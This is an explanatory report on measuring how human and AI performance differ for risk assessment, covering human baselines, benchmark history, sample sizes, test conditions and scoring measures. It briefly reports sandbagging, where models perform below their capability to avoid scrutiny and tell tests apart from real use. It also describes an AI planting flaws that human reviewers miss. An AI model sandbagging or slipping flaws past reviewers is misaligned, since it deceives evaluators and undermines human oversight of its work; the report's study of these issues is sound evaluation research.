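# Measuring differences between human and AI task performance for AI risk assessment

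## What does it mean to compare people and AI on a task, and why does it bear on risk?

Comparing human and AI task performance means giving people and AI systems the same work, scoring both by the same rule, and measuring the difference in their scores. Researchers have made such comparisons for decades, mostly to track progress. More recently, companies and governments have begun using them to judge whether a new system could do serious harm. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists several aims of AI testing beyond tracking progress: estimating risks, assuring that a system is safe, and predicting whether future models could cause a catastrophe.

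What a comparison between AI and people shows about risk depends on who the people were, what the task was, and how the harm would come about. A higher score for the AI does not by itself show that it is dangerous. Some harms occur because AI does better than people, and others because it does worse.

### One task, two attempts

Suppose an employee returns from a work trip with thirty receipts and has to enter the date, amount, currency and category of each in a form. AI testers call this a task, meaning a specified problem with an input (the receipts) and a required output (the completed form). The employee takes forty minutes and gets 28 lines right. An AI model, working from photographs of the same receipts, gets 24 right in under a minute. Each result is a performance, which is what a person or system achieved on a task under particular conditions.

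Scores depend on the test conditions. The same model might get 29 if it had the company's expenses policy, a currency converter and an instruction to check its work. Evaluators use the term elicitation for their efforts to get an AI's best performance through prompts, tools and computing budget. Capability is what a person or system could achieve if it tried and had suitable conditions, and nobody observes it directly. A score of 29 would show that the model can do at least that well, provided the answers did not leak into its training data, but a score of 24 alone doesn't show how much better the model could do.

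If the model also used a browser to log in to the firm's expenses site, fill in the claim and submit it, it would be working as an agent, meaning an AI model that works through many steps with tools. If a researcher collected five hundred such claims with an answer key, they would form a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. The human baseline would be the measured performance of a stated group of people, say forty office administrators, on the tasks given to the AI. The one employee makes a poor baseline because she may have been tired and nobody knows how typical she is.

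### Why people are the usual reference point

Twenty-four lines out of thirty is 80%, but we can't tell whether that is good without knowing how well people do the same task. If administrators reach 99%, a firm would be unwise to hand the work over to the model. If they reach 75% because half the receipts are smudged, the model does the task better than they do.

The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* gives two reasons for measuring AI against people. First, benchmark results on their own mean little to non-specialists, and even AI researchers struggle to say what they imply for real work. Second, human abilities stay roughly fixed while AI scores climb every year, so comparison with people remains useful until AI passes the full range of human performance. The OECD is mainly concerned with education and jobs, but the comparison also matters for risk assessment.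 Banks, laboratories and power companies plan their security around human attackers, most of whom are slow and unskilled, and how far an AI is from human performance gives some idea of how long those plans will keep working.

Evaluators can also compare a model with its predecessor, with existing tools, or with an absolute standard. Comparing a model with its predecessor takes little effort and shows what a new release adds to what is already available, but it cannot show whether either model is dangerous. Existing tools, such as a search engine or commercial hacking software, are the natural comparison when the concern is what AI adds to the means a criminal already has. Sometimes an absolute standard is enough, such as whether an intrusion into a hospital network succeeded, regardless of whether a person could have done the same.

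*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for developers who test models for chemical and biological dangers, covers tests with or without a human baseline. Under the standard, developers who have a baseline report the number of participants, their results, and any differences between the human and AI tests. If they have no baseline, they explain why, supply another reference point, such as earlier models' scores or expert judgement, and justify using it to judge the risk.

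### Four routes from a difference to a harm

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects on society. A difference between people and AI can contribute to these harms in at least four ways, and the direction of the difference that should worry an evaluator varies between them.

Some attacks are rare partly because few people know how to carry them out. An AI with the relevant knowledge can pass it on to someone who wants to do harm. That person may be a novice, so an AI that knows more than they do can raise the risk even if it falls well short of a professional virologist. But matching the virologist on a written test does not show that a novice could use the AI's answers. The most direct evidence comes from what Bengio and colleagues call uplift studies, which compare people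 who have the AI with a baseline, such as people who have only the internet. They report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 after tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. An inconclusive result was enough for these companies to act, which is arguably the right standard for a harm of that size.

A fraud that once needed fifty callers could be done without their labour or their silence if AI can make the calls. AI could also replace human labour in AI research, and Bengio and colleagues give AI systems speeding up that work as one way that progress before 2030 could accelerate dramatically. It therefore matters whether AI reaches or passes human level, but an average score can mislead. If an AI excels at nine steps of a project and fails at the tenth, someone still has to do the tenth, so the AI's weakest step may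 matter more than its average. Price also matters, because mediocre work can do damage if it is cheap enough to produce in bulk.

People oversee AI systems by reading the code, plans and reports that the systems produce. As AI becomes more capable than its overseers, they become more likely to approve work they do not understand. Comparing people and AI on the same task only partly captures this risk, because oversight depends on how well people can check the work rather than how well they can do it. Checking can be much easier than doing. Most people, for example, can verify a completed sudoku that they could not have solved. A reviewer with good tests may therefore keep control of an AI that writes far better software than she does. But an AI that is no better than her at programming might still plant a flaw that she misses.

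A hospital or a court may misplace its trust in an AI, giving it work that it does worse than the staff did because its output looks competent. This risk comes from AI performing worse than people, and it grows when users believe otherwise. An evaluator who wants to be careful about misuse should assume that the AI's capability is near the top of the plausible range, but to be careful about reliance, she should assume that its ordinary performance is near the bottom. No single conservative estimate serves both purposes, and a generous score published to warn about misuse can end up promoting the product.

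Developers and regulators decide how large a difference should trigger action by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of capability at which they require stronger safeguards.

### A short history of "superhuman"

In 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning world champion, so it was clear which human the machine was being compared with. In image recognition and language, "human performance" came to mean something less specific.

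ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs. From 2010, programs competed in an annual contest to sort images from it into 1,000 categories. A program could name five categories for each image, and its answer counted as an error only if none of the five was correct. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winner's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 6.7% in 2014. That raised the question of how well a person would do.

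*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports tests of two people, who labelled images using an interface that listed all 1,000 categories with 13 example pictures each. The first practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images and got 5.1% wrong, against 6.8% for GoogLeNet, that year's winning program, on the same images. The second practised on only 100, then labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. On the 204 images that both people labelled, the researchers also counted an image as correct if either person had it right, which gave an error rate of 2.4%, against 4.9% for GoogLeNet. Choosing the better of two answers after the fact overstates human accuracy, but it indicates what a pair of careful people might approach. Human error on ImageNet was therefore 2.4%, 5.1% or 12.0%, depending on who was tested and how their answers were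 scored, but later work mostly quoted the 5.1%.

In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported an error rate of 4.94% on the ImageNet challenge, which it described as the first published case of a program surpassing people there. (*Introduction to Computer Vision* credits ResNet, which won later that year with 3.57%.) The program's lead was 0.16 percentage points over one well-practised person tested on 1,500 images. The random choice of images alone gives that person's error rate a standard error of almost 0.6 points, so the result was in effect a tie. ResNet's lead was clearer, and by 2017 the winning error rate was down to 2.25% and the organisers retired the track.

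*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* cautioned that a better score on this dataset did not mean that machine vision was better than human vision in general, though headlines tended to leave this out. People and models made different kinds of error. Russakovsky and colleagues attributed 37% of their first annotator's errors to fine distinctions, such as those among the more than 120 breeds of dog in the dataset. About a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors involved small or thin objects, and the annotator made no errors of that kind.

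The benchmark's labels had problems too. In *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022), a panel of five reviewers examined all 676 apparent mistakes by a strong image model. In 298 cases, the model's answer was correct or defensible, or the official label was at fault, and the model's accuracy rose from 96.3% to 97.9%. But about 41% of the remaining mistakes would be obvious to a person who knew the categories. When people and machines both score near the top of a benchmark, a gap of a point or two between them may therefore come from problems with the labels.

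Language benchmarks followed a similar course, but faster. GLUE, a set of nine English-language tasks, appeared in 2018. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured human performance on it by hiring non-experts online and giving them brief instructions and 20 examples per task. These workers averaged 87.1, against 83.9 for the best system at the time. Nangia and Bowman called this a conservative estimate of human ability and warned that little headroom remained. A harder successor, SuperGLUE, came out in 2019. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) recorded that Microsoft's DeBERTa model had passed SuperGLUE's human baseline on average, by 90.3 to 89.8, though not on every task.

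The claim that DeBERTa's average score passed the human one is fragile, because it depends on leaving out two small diagnostic test sets. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) added these sets, which the official average excludes, and recalculated the scores with a geometric mean, which takes a root of the scores' product instead of dividing their sum. People then led by 88.7 to 87.6. The added sets account for the reversal, since DeBERTa leads on the eight official tasks by either method.

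By 2023 the human baseline had fallen to eighth place on SuperGLUE and 23rd on GLUE. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined how researchers had produced the human scores. On almost every SuperGLUE task, people had answered only a sample of the questions that the systems answered, in one case 3% of them. Some human scores were majority votes among several workers, which cancel out one person's mistakes, while others were averages of individual scores. Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, with some rates undisclosed, and people trailed the systems by one of the larger margins on the task that paid $3.60.

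The answer keys also contained errors. One question asked what changes the motion of a moving object, and the key marked "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. A person could get both right only by luck, but a system trained on thousands of examples from the same source can learn the habits of the people who wrote the key and score points for it.

Declerck and colleagues saw no real evidence that the language models of the time were superhuman, but they also said that without properly designed tests, nobody could claim that people were still better. Bad baselines leave the question open in both directions, which people who cite the paper against AI sometimes forget.

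In 2024 the journal *Nature* ran a headline saying that AI now beats humans at basic tasks. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied in *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* that beating people on a benchmark named after an ability is different from beating them at the ability. A name like "reading comprehension" describes what a test's designers hope it measures. Psychologists use the term construct validity for whether a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The word "superhuman" is also ambiguous. The OECD separates quantitatively superhuman performance, where AI does what people do but faster, more accurately or over more data, from qualitatively superhuman performance, which is beyond the scope of human abilities. The ImageNet and GLUE claims were all of the quantitative kind.

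### Performance and competence

Linguists since Noam Chomsky have distinguished competence, what someone knows, from performance, what they do when asked to show it. A person who says "I swimmed yesterday", for example, usually knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected this distinction. A system may fail a test because it lacks an ability, or because something incidental about the test kept it from showing that ability. Competence in this sense is close to capability, although capability also includes what a system could do with better tools.

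Developmental psychologists have long dealt with this problem. Babies readily drop their toys, which could suggest that they don't expect things to fall. But when experimenters show them an object floating in mid-air, they stare at it for longer than at one resting on a surface, as if surprised. They probably drop toys because of poor motor control. Removing an obstacle to performance can also confirm that a difference in ability is real. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to talk, and one explanation was that they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, so a missing ability is the more likely explanation.

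Firestone draws three rules for fair comparison from this tradition, each with a case from image recognition:

- *Give machines human limits.* Tiny changes to a picture, invisible to people, can make a program mistake a cat for a dog. When researchers made such changes work on programs that saw through a simulated human retina, the altered pictures began to look like dogs to people as well.
- *Give people machine limits.* Programs confidently labelled certain patterns of visual noise as a "crossword puzzle". That looked absurd until experimenters made people choose from the program's own list of labels, and people tended to agree with the program more often than chance would predict.
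- *Fit the task to each.* People can recognise an object from a small patch of a picture until the patch shrinks past a critical size, when their accuracy collapses. Programs seemed to decline gradually, but they had been looking at patches chosen for people. With patches chosen for programs, their accuracy collapsed too.

Some differences remained after this treatment. Nine image-recognition networks learned to tell whether two shapes were touching, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. Firestone takes this as a sign of a real gap in those networks. The networks date from the late 2010s, so the result is now more useful as an example of the method than as a fact about current AI.

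People deserve the same allowance, and often do not get it. The second ImageNet annotator made 48.8% of their errors by overlooking the right category among the thousand available. Russakovsky and colleagues observed that an annotator can usually see that such a category fits once someone points it out. These errors were failures of performance, and more practice would have removed many of them. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, in its advice on designing the human side of a study, notes that people tire over a long session and algorithms do not. Choosing and preparing the people is a design problem too. The opposite mistake is to score machines against an inflated picture of what people can do, a bias that the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation" in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*. A critic who faults an AI for an inconsistency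 should first find out how consistent people are.

Correct answers, like wrong ones, can give a false picture of what a solver understands. Mitchell describes a test of this in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. Her group gave people and several leading AI models of 2025 puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one, and asked them to state the rule as well. When people produced the right grid, they gave the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. A fair share of the models' correct answers therefore rested on a wrong or unintended rule, and their accuracy score overstated their grasp of the idea. When the models worked from pictures instead of text, accuracy sometimes understated their grasp, because they stated the right rule but misjudged the grid's dimensions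 and so drew it wrong.

The distinction matters for risk assessment because a model that fails a dangerous task with one set of prompts, tools and budget may succeed when someone else supplies better ones. The model may also have performed below its capabilities in the test, possibly to avoid further scrutiny, which Bengio and colleagues call sandbagging. They report that it has become more common for models to tell tests apart from real use. If the people in a study perform poorly because they were underpaid or had no time to practise, the AI's lead looks larger than it is. That result would falsely alarm an evaluator worried about misuse and falsely reassure a hospital deciding whether to rely on the system.

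## Which people should an AI be compared with, and under what conditions?

An evaluator who wants a human baseline has to decide whom to test and what to let them use. The right group depends on the risk being assessed. It could be the clerks an AI might replace, the criminals it might help or the reviewers who have to catch its mistakes, and the AI can perform better than one of these groups and worse than another.

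### From the public to the best in the field

Comparing an AI with a sample of the general public shows whether it can do what ordinary people can. This matters for harms that need many people but little training, such as telephone fraud, and for judging whether customers could catch an AI's mistakes. The organisers of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, recruited 486 people without regard to specialist training. *VISTA* (2026) reports that ten newcomers tried each game without instructions, with a soft limit of 20 minutes and a hard limit of 30. The organisers kept a game only if at least two people completed every level, and their baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who finished it. These rules exclude people who got stuck and games that almost nobody could complete, so an AI that falls short of the baseline may still do better than some of the people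 who played.

For misuse, evaluators often care about novices, meaning people with no training in the field. Their unaided performance indicates how much help an AI would have to give them before they became dangerous. But novices vary widely. A biology undergraduate and a retired bookkeeper are both novices at culturing viruses, but the undergraduate needs much less help. Testing several groups on the same questions avoids relying on just one. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of language models' cognitive abilities, includes results from 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 IT engineers.

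Typical professionals are the people AI might replace, and often the ones who would review its work. METR, a research organisation that measures AI by how long people take to do the same tasks, pays experienced professionals to do them. Estimating how long a professional would take is cheaper, but it is no substitute for testing people, however precisely the professional is described. *WeirdML Time Horizons* asked four language models how long a median AI researcher would need for each of 17 machine-learning tasks, working alone with internet access but no AI, and with five scored submissions. For three of the tasks, the author had also made estimates by hand, and the models' estimates were three to eight times as long.

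Capability thresholds often refer to experts, but expertise is narrow. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests whether AI can predict the results of scientific experiments, matched the people in its human baseline to tasks in their own subfields. About three-quarters of them held doctorates, but without the matching, a physicist with a doctorate might have counted as an expert on cell cultures.

An evaluator who wants to know whether AI could advance a field faster than people already do should compare it with the best people in that field. For *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) recruited 24 researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two of them attempted each of eight AI research problems, and the best attempt on each became the baseline. Such a baseline rises with the number of people who attempt each problem, so a "top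 expert" score is hard to interpret without that number. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of two people is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of three 0.85 and the best of ten 1.54.

Jaffe and Sherburn compared the average of six runs of each model with the best person, a choice that favours people in this case. Claude Opus 5.5 still used computing for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

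Teams are the natural comparison when the worry is that AI could replace a whole organisation, such as a hacking group or a weapons programme. Colleagues divide the work and catch each other's mistakes, so a lone expert's performance understates what people can do together. Combining separate answers afterwards, as the ImageNet researchers did with their two annotators, reproduces some of this checking but not the division of labour. Cost is one obstacle to testing real teams, since each attempt by a single expert in TasteVal cost $9,123 on average, including computing. An evaluator who compares many copies of a model working together with one person should at least say that the person worked alone.

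### A sample of adults or a scale for everyone

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes a reference group for general use: a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (a high-school diploma in the United States). It requires this schooling because real-world situations call for knowledge and abilities that formal education usually develops. The paper divides intelligence into ten faculties, such as memory, attention and reasoning, and would give AI systems and the sample the same tasks in each. A system's result in each faculty is the percentage of the sample that it outperforms.

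They would treat a score below the median in any faculty as a significant weakness, and scores above the median in all ten as a sign that the system would do well in many real situations. Most people would not meet the second standard. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would score above the median in all of them. The actual share is higher because people who are good at one tend to be good at others.

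A representative sample can leave out the most skilled people, which is a problem for risk assessment. Suppose one adult in 10,000 has the skills to carry out some dangerous procedure. A sample of 1,000 adults has less than a 10% chance of including one such person. Burnell and colleagues accept that no practical sample covers the full range of human ability, and say that even a system at the 99th percentile in every faculty would need further scrutiny. Their sample could show that AI has caught up with most people, which is relevant to jobs and everyday reliance on AI, but it would give little information about the rare skills that make a few people dangerous.

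In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) object to the idea of a single "human level". They argue that an average hides the variation among people and often comes from whoever was easy to recruit, such as graduate students or online workers, mostly from rich Western countries. They propose instead to rate each question by the share of the world's population that could answer it. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that only one in 10,000 can answer is at level 4. Any group of people, or an AI, can then be placed on the same scale.

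Levels are useful for assessing misuse risk because they correspond to numbers of people. About 800,000 of the world's roughly eight billion people could answer a question at level 4. If an AI could really pass on a dangerous skill that rare, the number of people able to use that skill would depend mainly on who had access to the AI.

But nobody has tested the world's population. Romero and colleagues start from existing results, tell a language model who took the test, and ask it to estimate how everyone else would have done. To check the method, they gave models the results of one subgroup, such as the younger participants, and had them estimate the results of the full sample. On ICAR, a set of reasoning puzzles, five models were off by 3 or 4 percentage points on average, compared with an error of about 7 points from assuming that the subgroup was typical.

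On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, the error was 12 to 16 points. The models' estimates also followed the true results less closely (correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.7) than the raw subgroup results did (about 0.83), so the adjustment made the results worse. This was still an easier problem than the real one, because the subgroup was part of the sample to be estimated. Romero and colleagues also warn that language models have a Western bias and that the errors on TIMSS grew with cultural distance.

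The criticism of "human level" is stronger than the case for the numerical levels proposed to replace it. An evaluator can act on the criticism now by naming the group tested and roughly estimating how rare its skills are. The numerical levels require much more data from people outside the usual samples.

### How many people are enough

Suppose ten virologists average 40% on a test, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and an AI scores 48%. Is the AI better than the average virologist?

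The average score of ten virologists is only an estimate of the average for all virologists. Its standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people, which is 15/√10, or about 4.7 points. With ten people, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.26 standard errors each way, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 51%. The AI's 48% falls inside that range, so the study does not show that the AI's score differs from the average virologist's.

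But 48% is also about half a standard deviation above the experts' mean. If their scores follow a normal distribution, the AI would be near the 70th percentile of virologists. The two results are compatible because the interval describes uncertainty about the experts' average, while the percentile compares the AI with individual experts, whose scores vary much more. The percentile is also uncertain, since the AI would be near the 89th percentile if the true average were 29% and near the 43rd if it were 51%.

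Testing more virologists would narrow the interval. With sixteen virologists and the same mean and spread, it would extend just under 8 points to either side and barely exclude the AI's score. The evaluator would need about thirty to have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 8 points. Running the AI a thousand times would give a more precise estimate of its own score but would not reduce the uncertainty about the virologists. The calculation also assumes a random sample, so if all ten virologists came from one laboratory, the interval would be too narrow by an unknown amount.

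A finding of "no significant difference from experts" in a company's report should not reassure anyone in this case, because the AI may well be better than the average virologist. An evaluator worried about misuse should plan for that possibility.

### Matching the conditions

Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people and AI the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools. This is a sensible default, but Firestone's cases from image recognition showed that identical conditions can be unfair. In such cases, the evaluator has to choose a fair equivalent and report how the conditions differ.

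People usually come to a test less familiar with the material than an AI that has read much of what exists on the subject. SciPredict asked its experts each question twice, the second time with the background notes that the AI models received, though some of any improvement might come from having a second look. Jaffe and Sherburn paid their experts to read about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, but gave them only a general summary of the problem. ARC-AGI-3's organisers gave players no preparation because they wanted to see first attempts at unfamiliar games. Preparation also matters when assessing misuse, because a real attacker can study for a month, and a baseline from people who have never seen the material underestimates what that attacker could do.

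Tools can change what a test measures. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a test of memory for historical events, which measures searching instead if the AI can search the web. They would evaluate an AI system together with its built-in tools, because that is how people will use it, and would give human participants the same tools. For a dangerous task, banning the internet would make the human baseline artificially weak, since attackers already have internet access.

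Time limits range from seconds to days. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025), people saw a sentence one word at a time, at two words a second, and then had five seconds to answer a question about it. Late answers counted as wrong. This suits research into how people understand a sentence as they read it, but someone who understood the sentence and answered late gets the same mark as someone who did not understand it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* advises setting time limits that resemble a potential attacker's where possible. An attacker may have months, and few studies can give participants that long.

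Each participant in the sentence study did two practice items and answered a single question, so that tiredness and learning could not affect the results. With ten people per question, the study needed 5,380 answers. Few studies can do this, so most give each person many questions. AwarenessBench's participants had a session of up to five hours and were advised to take a break every 60 to 90 minutes. An evaluator who gives people forty questions should at least vary the order, so that the same ones do not always come last.

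Those participants received $70 if their answers passed quality checks, or $14 an hour for anyone who took the full five hours. A flat fee rewards finishing quickly. STREAM gives developers an invented example of a good incentive description, in which experts earn $200 an hour, with bonuses of $50 to $200 for high scores. Researchers can also screen out people who are not paying attention. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), a study of how people and AI could work together, paid 424 online fact-checkers £15 an hour and excluded four who failed simple attention checks. Such checks do not catch people who read the questions but make little effort.

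Evaluators can easily overlook how many attempts the AI and the people each get. A model that solves a problem on 30% of its tries has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten, if the tries are independent. If the evaluator counts the best of ten for the AI but allows each person one try, much of the AI's lead may come from the extra tries. Whether many attempts are realistic depends on the harm being assessed. A hacker can try a break-in repeatedly and see at once whether it worked, so ten tries may be a fair test. A novice following an AI's laboratory instructions, however, may be unable to tell which of ten versions is right.

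### People who use AI

Many professionals now work with AI, so it is becoming harder to tell how well they perform without it. An evaluator can ban AI, allow it, or allow it for part of the work. Jaffe and Sherburn allowed it for part of the work. Human experts and AI models both gave their experiments to the same AI programmer to carry out, but the experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. The comparison therefore separates research judgement from programming skill. The complementarity study gave its fact-checkers a vaguer rule, which let them look things up with AI but not rely on it exclusively. Their baseline falls somewhere between people working alone and people making full use of AI, so an AI's lead over it would be hard to interpret.

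Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *AppSci-Bench*, went further and let participants use a full AI assistant. Their benchmark tests whether an AI can do the job of an applied scientist who builds AI agents for businesses. In each of seven tasks, such as checking suppliers' invoices or handling airline bookings, the builder questions a simulated business user, explores the firm's systems and writes an agent, which the researchers score on new cases. Two people attempted each task, and neither had written it. They had a soft limit of four hours, compared with three for the AI, and could use the coding tool Claude Code with the model Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers compared the human scores with the average of three attempts by an AI builder that also ran on Opus 4.8.

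The two people's average score was higher than the AI's on four tasks and lower on three. On invoices, both people scored 0.99 out of 1 and the AI scored 0.72. On producing slides, the people averaged 0.54 and the AI scored 0.70. But on six of the seven tasks, the two people differed from each other by more than the AI differed from their average. On summarising customer calls, for example, they scored 0.45 and 0.74, and the AI scored 0.64. A 95% interval calculated from the two human scores, using the same method as for the ten virologists, covers the whole range from 0 to 1 on five of the tasks. The human scores are useful as examples of what a person with an assistant can do, as Srivastava and colleagues intended, but they can't show whether people or the AI are better at these tasks.

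People and AI differed most clearly in how they went about the work. On average, the participants got 83% of the relevant requirements out of the simulated user, though individuals ranged from 33% to 100%. The best model, Claude Opus 5, got 65%, and Opus 4.8 got 59%. The participants typically went back with more questions over twenty times per attempt, whereas the AI tended to ask its questions first and then build.

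Srivastava and colleagues note that non-AI baselines are rare for agents, and their own baseline also includes AI. They compare Opus 4.8 working alone with people working with Opus 4.8, which measures what a person adds. This comparison is useful when the concern is that AI will take over a kind of work, because the work no longer needs a person once adding one no longer improves the result. It is less suited to showing how much AI has changed what people can do, which requires a comparison with people working without AI. For misuse, the choice of baseline depends on what attackers already have. If a capable older model is freely available, people using that model are a better baseline for a new one than people using only a search engine.

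A larger study shows how much the result depends on which AI-assisted people the evaluator counts. In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) gave 246 people 20 reasoning problems each, with five hours to solve them and any tools they liked, including AI. They call such people "centaurs". The average participant ranked near the middle of the AI models, while the top 15 together scored above every model working alone.

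Patel and colleagues call this a pilot and advise against reading it as a contest. About 15 minutes per problem was too little for most people to consult an AI, check its answer and improve it. The study also doesn't show whether the best participants supplied reasoning of their own or only picked well among the AI's answers. These 15 people also qualified by their scores on the same problems, about 15 answers each, so some were probably lucky. Testing them again on new problems would show how much of their lead was skill.

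AI-assisted baselines also go out of date. A study that allows AI should name the model, because a person using Claude Opus 4.8 is a different baseline from the same person using its successor. If a study bans AI, it should say how it enforced the ban, since people working from home can open a chatbot.

### What a report has to say about its baseline

STREAM grades developers' reports on chemical and biological tests at two levels, a minimum and full credit. Its human baseline requirements cover most of the choices above.

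| | Minimum | Added for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| People | Number and qualifications; for experts, their field and their education or experience | How the developer recruited them, and anything likely to bias the sample |
| Results | Summary statistics, such as the mean | Uncertainty, reasons for the choice of statistics, and important differences from the AI's test |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How the developer motivated people, time spent on a typical question, and any problems during the test |

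All of this has to appear in the developer's own report, even if someone else ran the baseline. In other studies, even the number of participants can be missing. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of how well AI models do without writing out their reasoning, collected 733 attempts by people recruited through professional networks. Its records contain 31 participation entries, but these come from two sources that identify people differently, so the number of individuals is unknown. This matters because several attempts by one person tell us less about people in general than the same number of attempts by different people.

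STREAM expects developers to omit a human baseline only if testing people is infeasible, because of cost, law or safety, or uninformative, for instance because earlier models already far surpassed experts. Expert judgement can be used instead, and is more convincing if a panel agrees, over several rounds, on the scores that should cause concern. Another substitute is comparison with other models, but STREAM warns that if each new model only has to look unremarkable beside the last, models can gradually become dangerous without any single comparison showing a worrying change.

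STREAM assesses how a baseline is reported, not how good it is, so a developer could earn full credit for accurately describing a small, weak baseline. There is less guidance on the quality of baselines. *Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to consider human or AI baselines according to the purpose of the test. For tests that compare AI with another way of doing the work, it recommends validated, statistically robust baselines, so that a reader can tell whether a score of 10% is strong or poor. The baseline of ten virologists would probably not meet that standard, and AppSci-Bench's pairs would fall far short of it.

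The document covers only existing, automatically graded tests. It excludes agents, assessments that need specialist judgement, studies of people using AI, and the interpretation of results. For severe risks, the choice of people to compare with the AI matters most in these areas, and the document leaves that choice to the evaluator.

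## How can the difference be expressed as a number?

An evaluator who has scores for an AI and for a group of people can subtract one from the other, compare their errors, rank the AI among the people, or ask judges whose work is better. The same results can look like a tie on one measure and a wide gap on another.

### Points, errors and margins over chance

The simplest measure is the difference in score, which is the AI's percentage minus the people's. Suppose people answer 96% of the questions on a test correctly and an AI answers 98%. The difference is only two percentage points, but the ratio of error rates is (100 − 96)/(100 − 98) = 2, so the people made twice as many errors. At those rates, a firm that processes 10,000 invoices a month would have 400 mistakes to find if people did the work and 200 if the AI did.

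The ratio doesn't show how common errors are. Error rates of 0.02% and 0.01% also differ by a factor of two, but few firms would notice the difference. Mistakes in the answer key also distort the ratio. If the key is wrong for 1.5% of the questions in the example and both sides are marked wrong on them, the real error rates are 2.5% and 0.5%, a ratio of five rather than two.

On very hard tasks, success rates are more informative than failure rates. An AI that breaks into 4% of test systems succeeds twice as often as hackers who break into 2%, yet their failure rates of 96% and 98% look almost the same. The difference in log odds works for both very easy and very hard tasks. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the evaluator subtracts the natural logarithm of the people's odds from that of the AI's. The difference is 0.71 for success rates of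 98% against 96% and for 4% against 2%, but only 0.08 for 51% against 49%. Few reports use this measure, probably because the unit means little to most readers.

Guessing can also make a difference look smaller than it is. On a test with four choices per question, someone who knows nothing should score about 25%. If an AI scores 70% and people score 85%, the AI's score is 82% of the human score. Subtracting 25 from both gives (70 − 25)/(85 − 25) = 0.75, so the AI has three-quarters of the human margin over chance. This correction assumes that people who don't know an answer guess at random, but many can rule out an option or two. The ratio is also unreliable when people score barely above chance. If they score 27% and the AI scores 29%, the ratio is 2, even though the scores differ by only two points.

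### Rank among people

A standardised difference is the AI's score minus the people's average, divided by the standard deviation of individual people's scores. In the earlier example, the AI led the virologists by 8 points and the standard deviation of their scores was 15 points, so the AI was about half a standard deviation ahead. Because the points cancel out, an evaluator can use this measure to compare leads on tests with different scoring systems.

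But the result depends on how much the people vary. If the ten virologists had similar training and a standard deviation of 5 points, the same eight-point lead would be 1.6 standard deviations. Selecting people with similar training can therefore make an AI look exceptional. Dividing by the standard error of the average instead gives a number that grows with the sample size, so it measures certainty about the lead rather than its size.

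A percentile is the share of people who score below the AI. With the narrower spread, and still assuming a normal distribution, the same AI would be near the 95th percentile of virologists instead of the 70th. Percentiles are easy to explain, but they don't show how far apart the scores are. An AI that beats every participant by one point has the same percentile as an AI that beats them all by fifty. This is a serious drawback for an evaluator worried about rare and dangerous skills, because percentiles are least informative at the top of the range.

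Some reports count how often the AI beats a fixed level of human performance. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation says that the model beat the human baseline for efficient play on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, and describes this as effectively human parity. That description may be too modest. If the baseline is the median among people who finished a level, as the organisers described it, a typical finisher would beat it only about half the time. But the 96% doesn't show how many fewer actions the model took than the baseline, or whether the best players would still beat the model.

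### Blind comparison by experts

A legal memo or a slide deck has no answer key, so researchers ask experts which of two pieces of work is better and report the share of comparisons that the AI wins. The main example is OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based each task on their own work and supplied a finished product, such as a spreadsheet or a presentation. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

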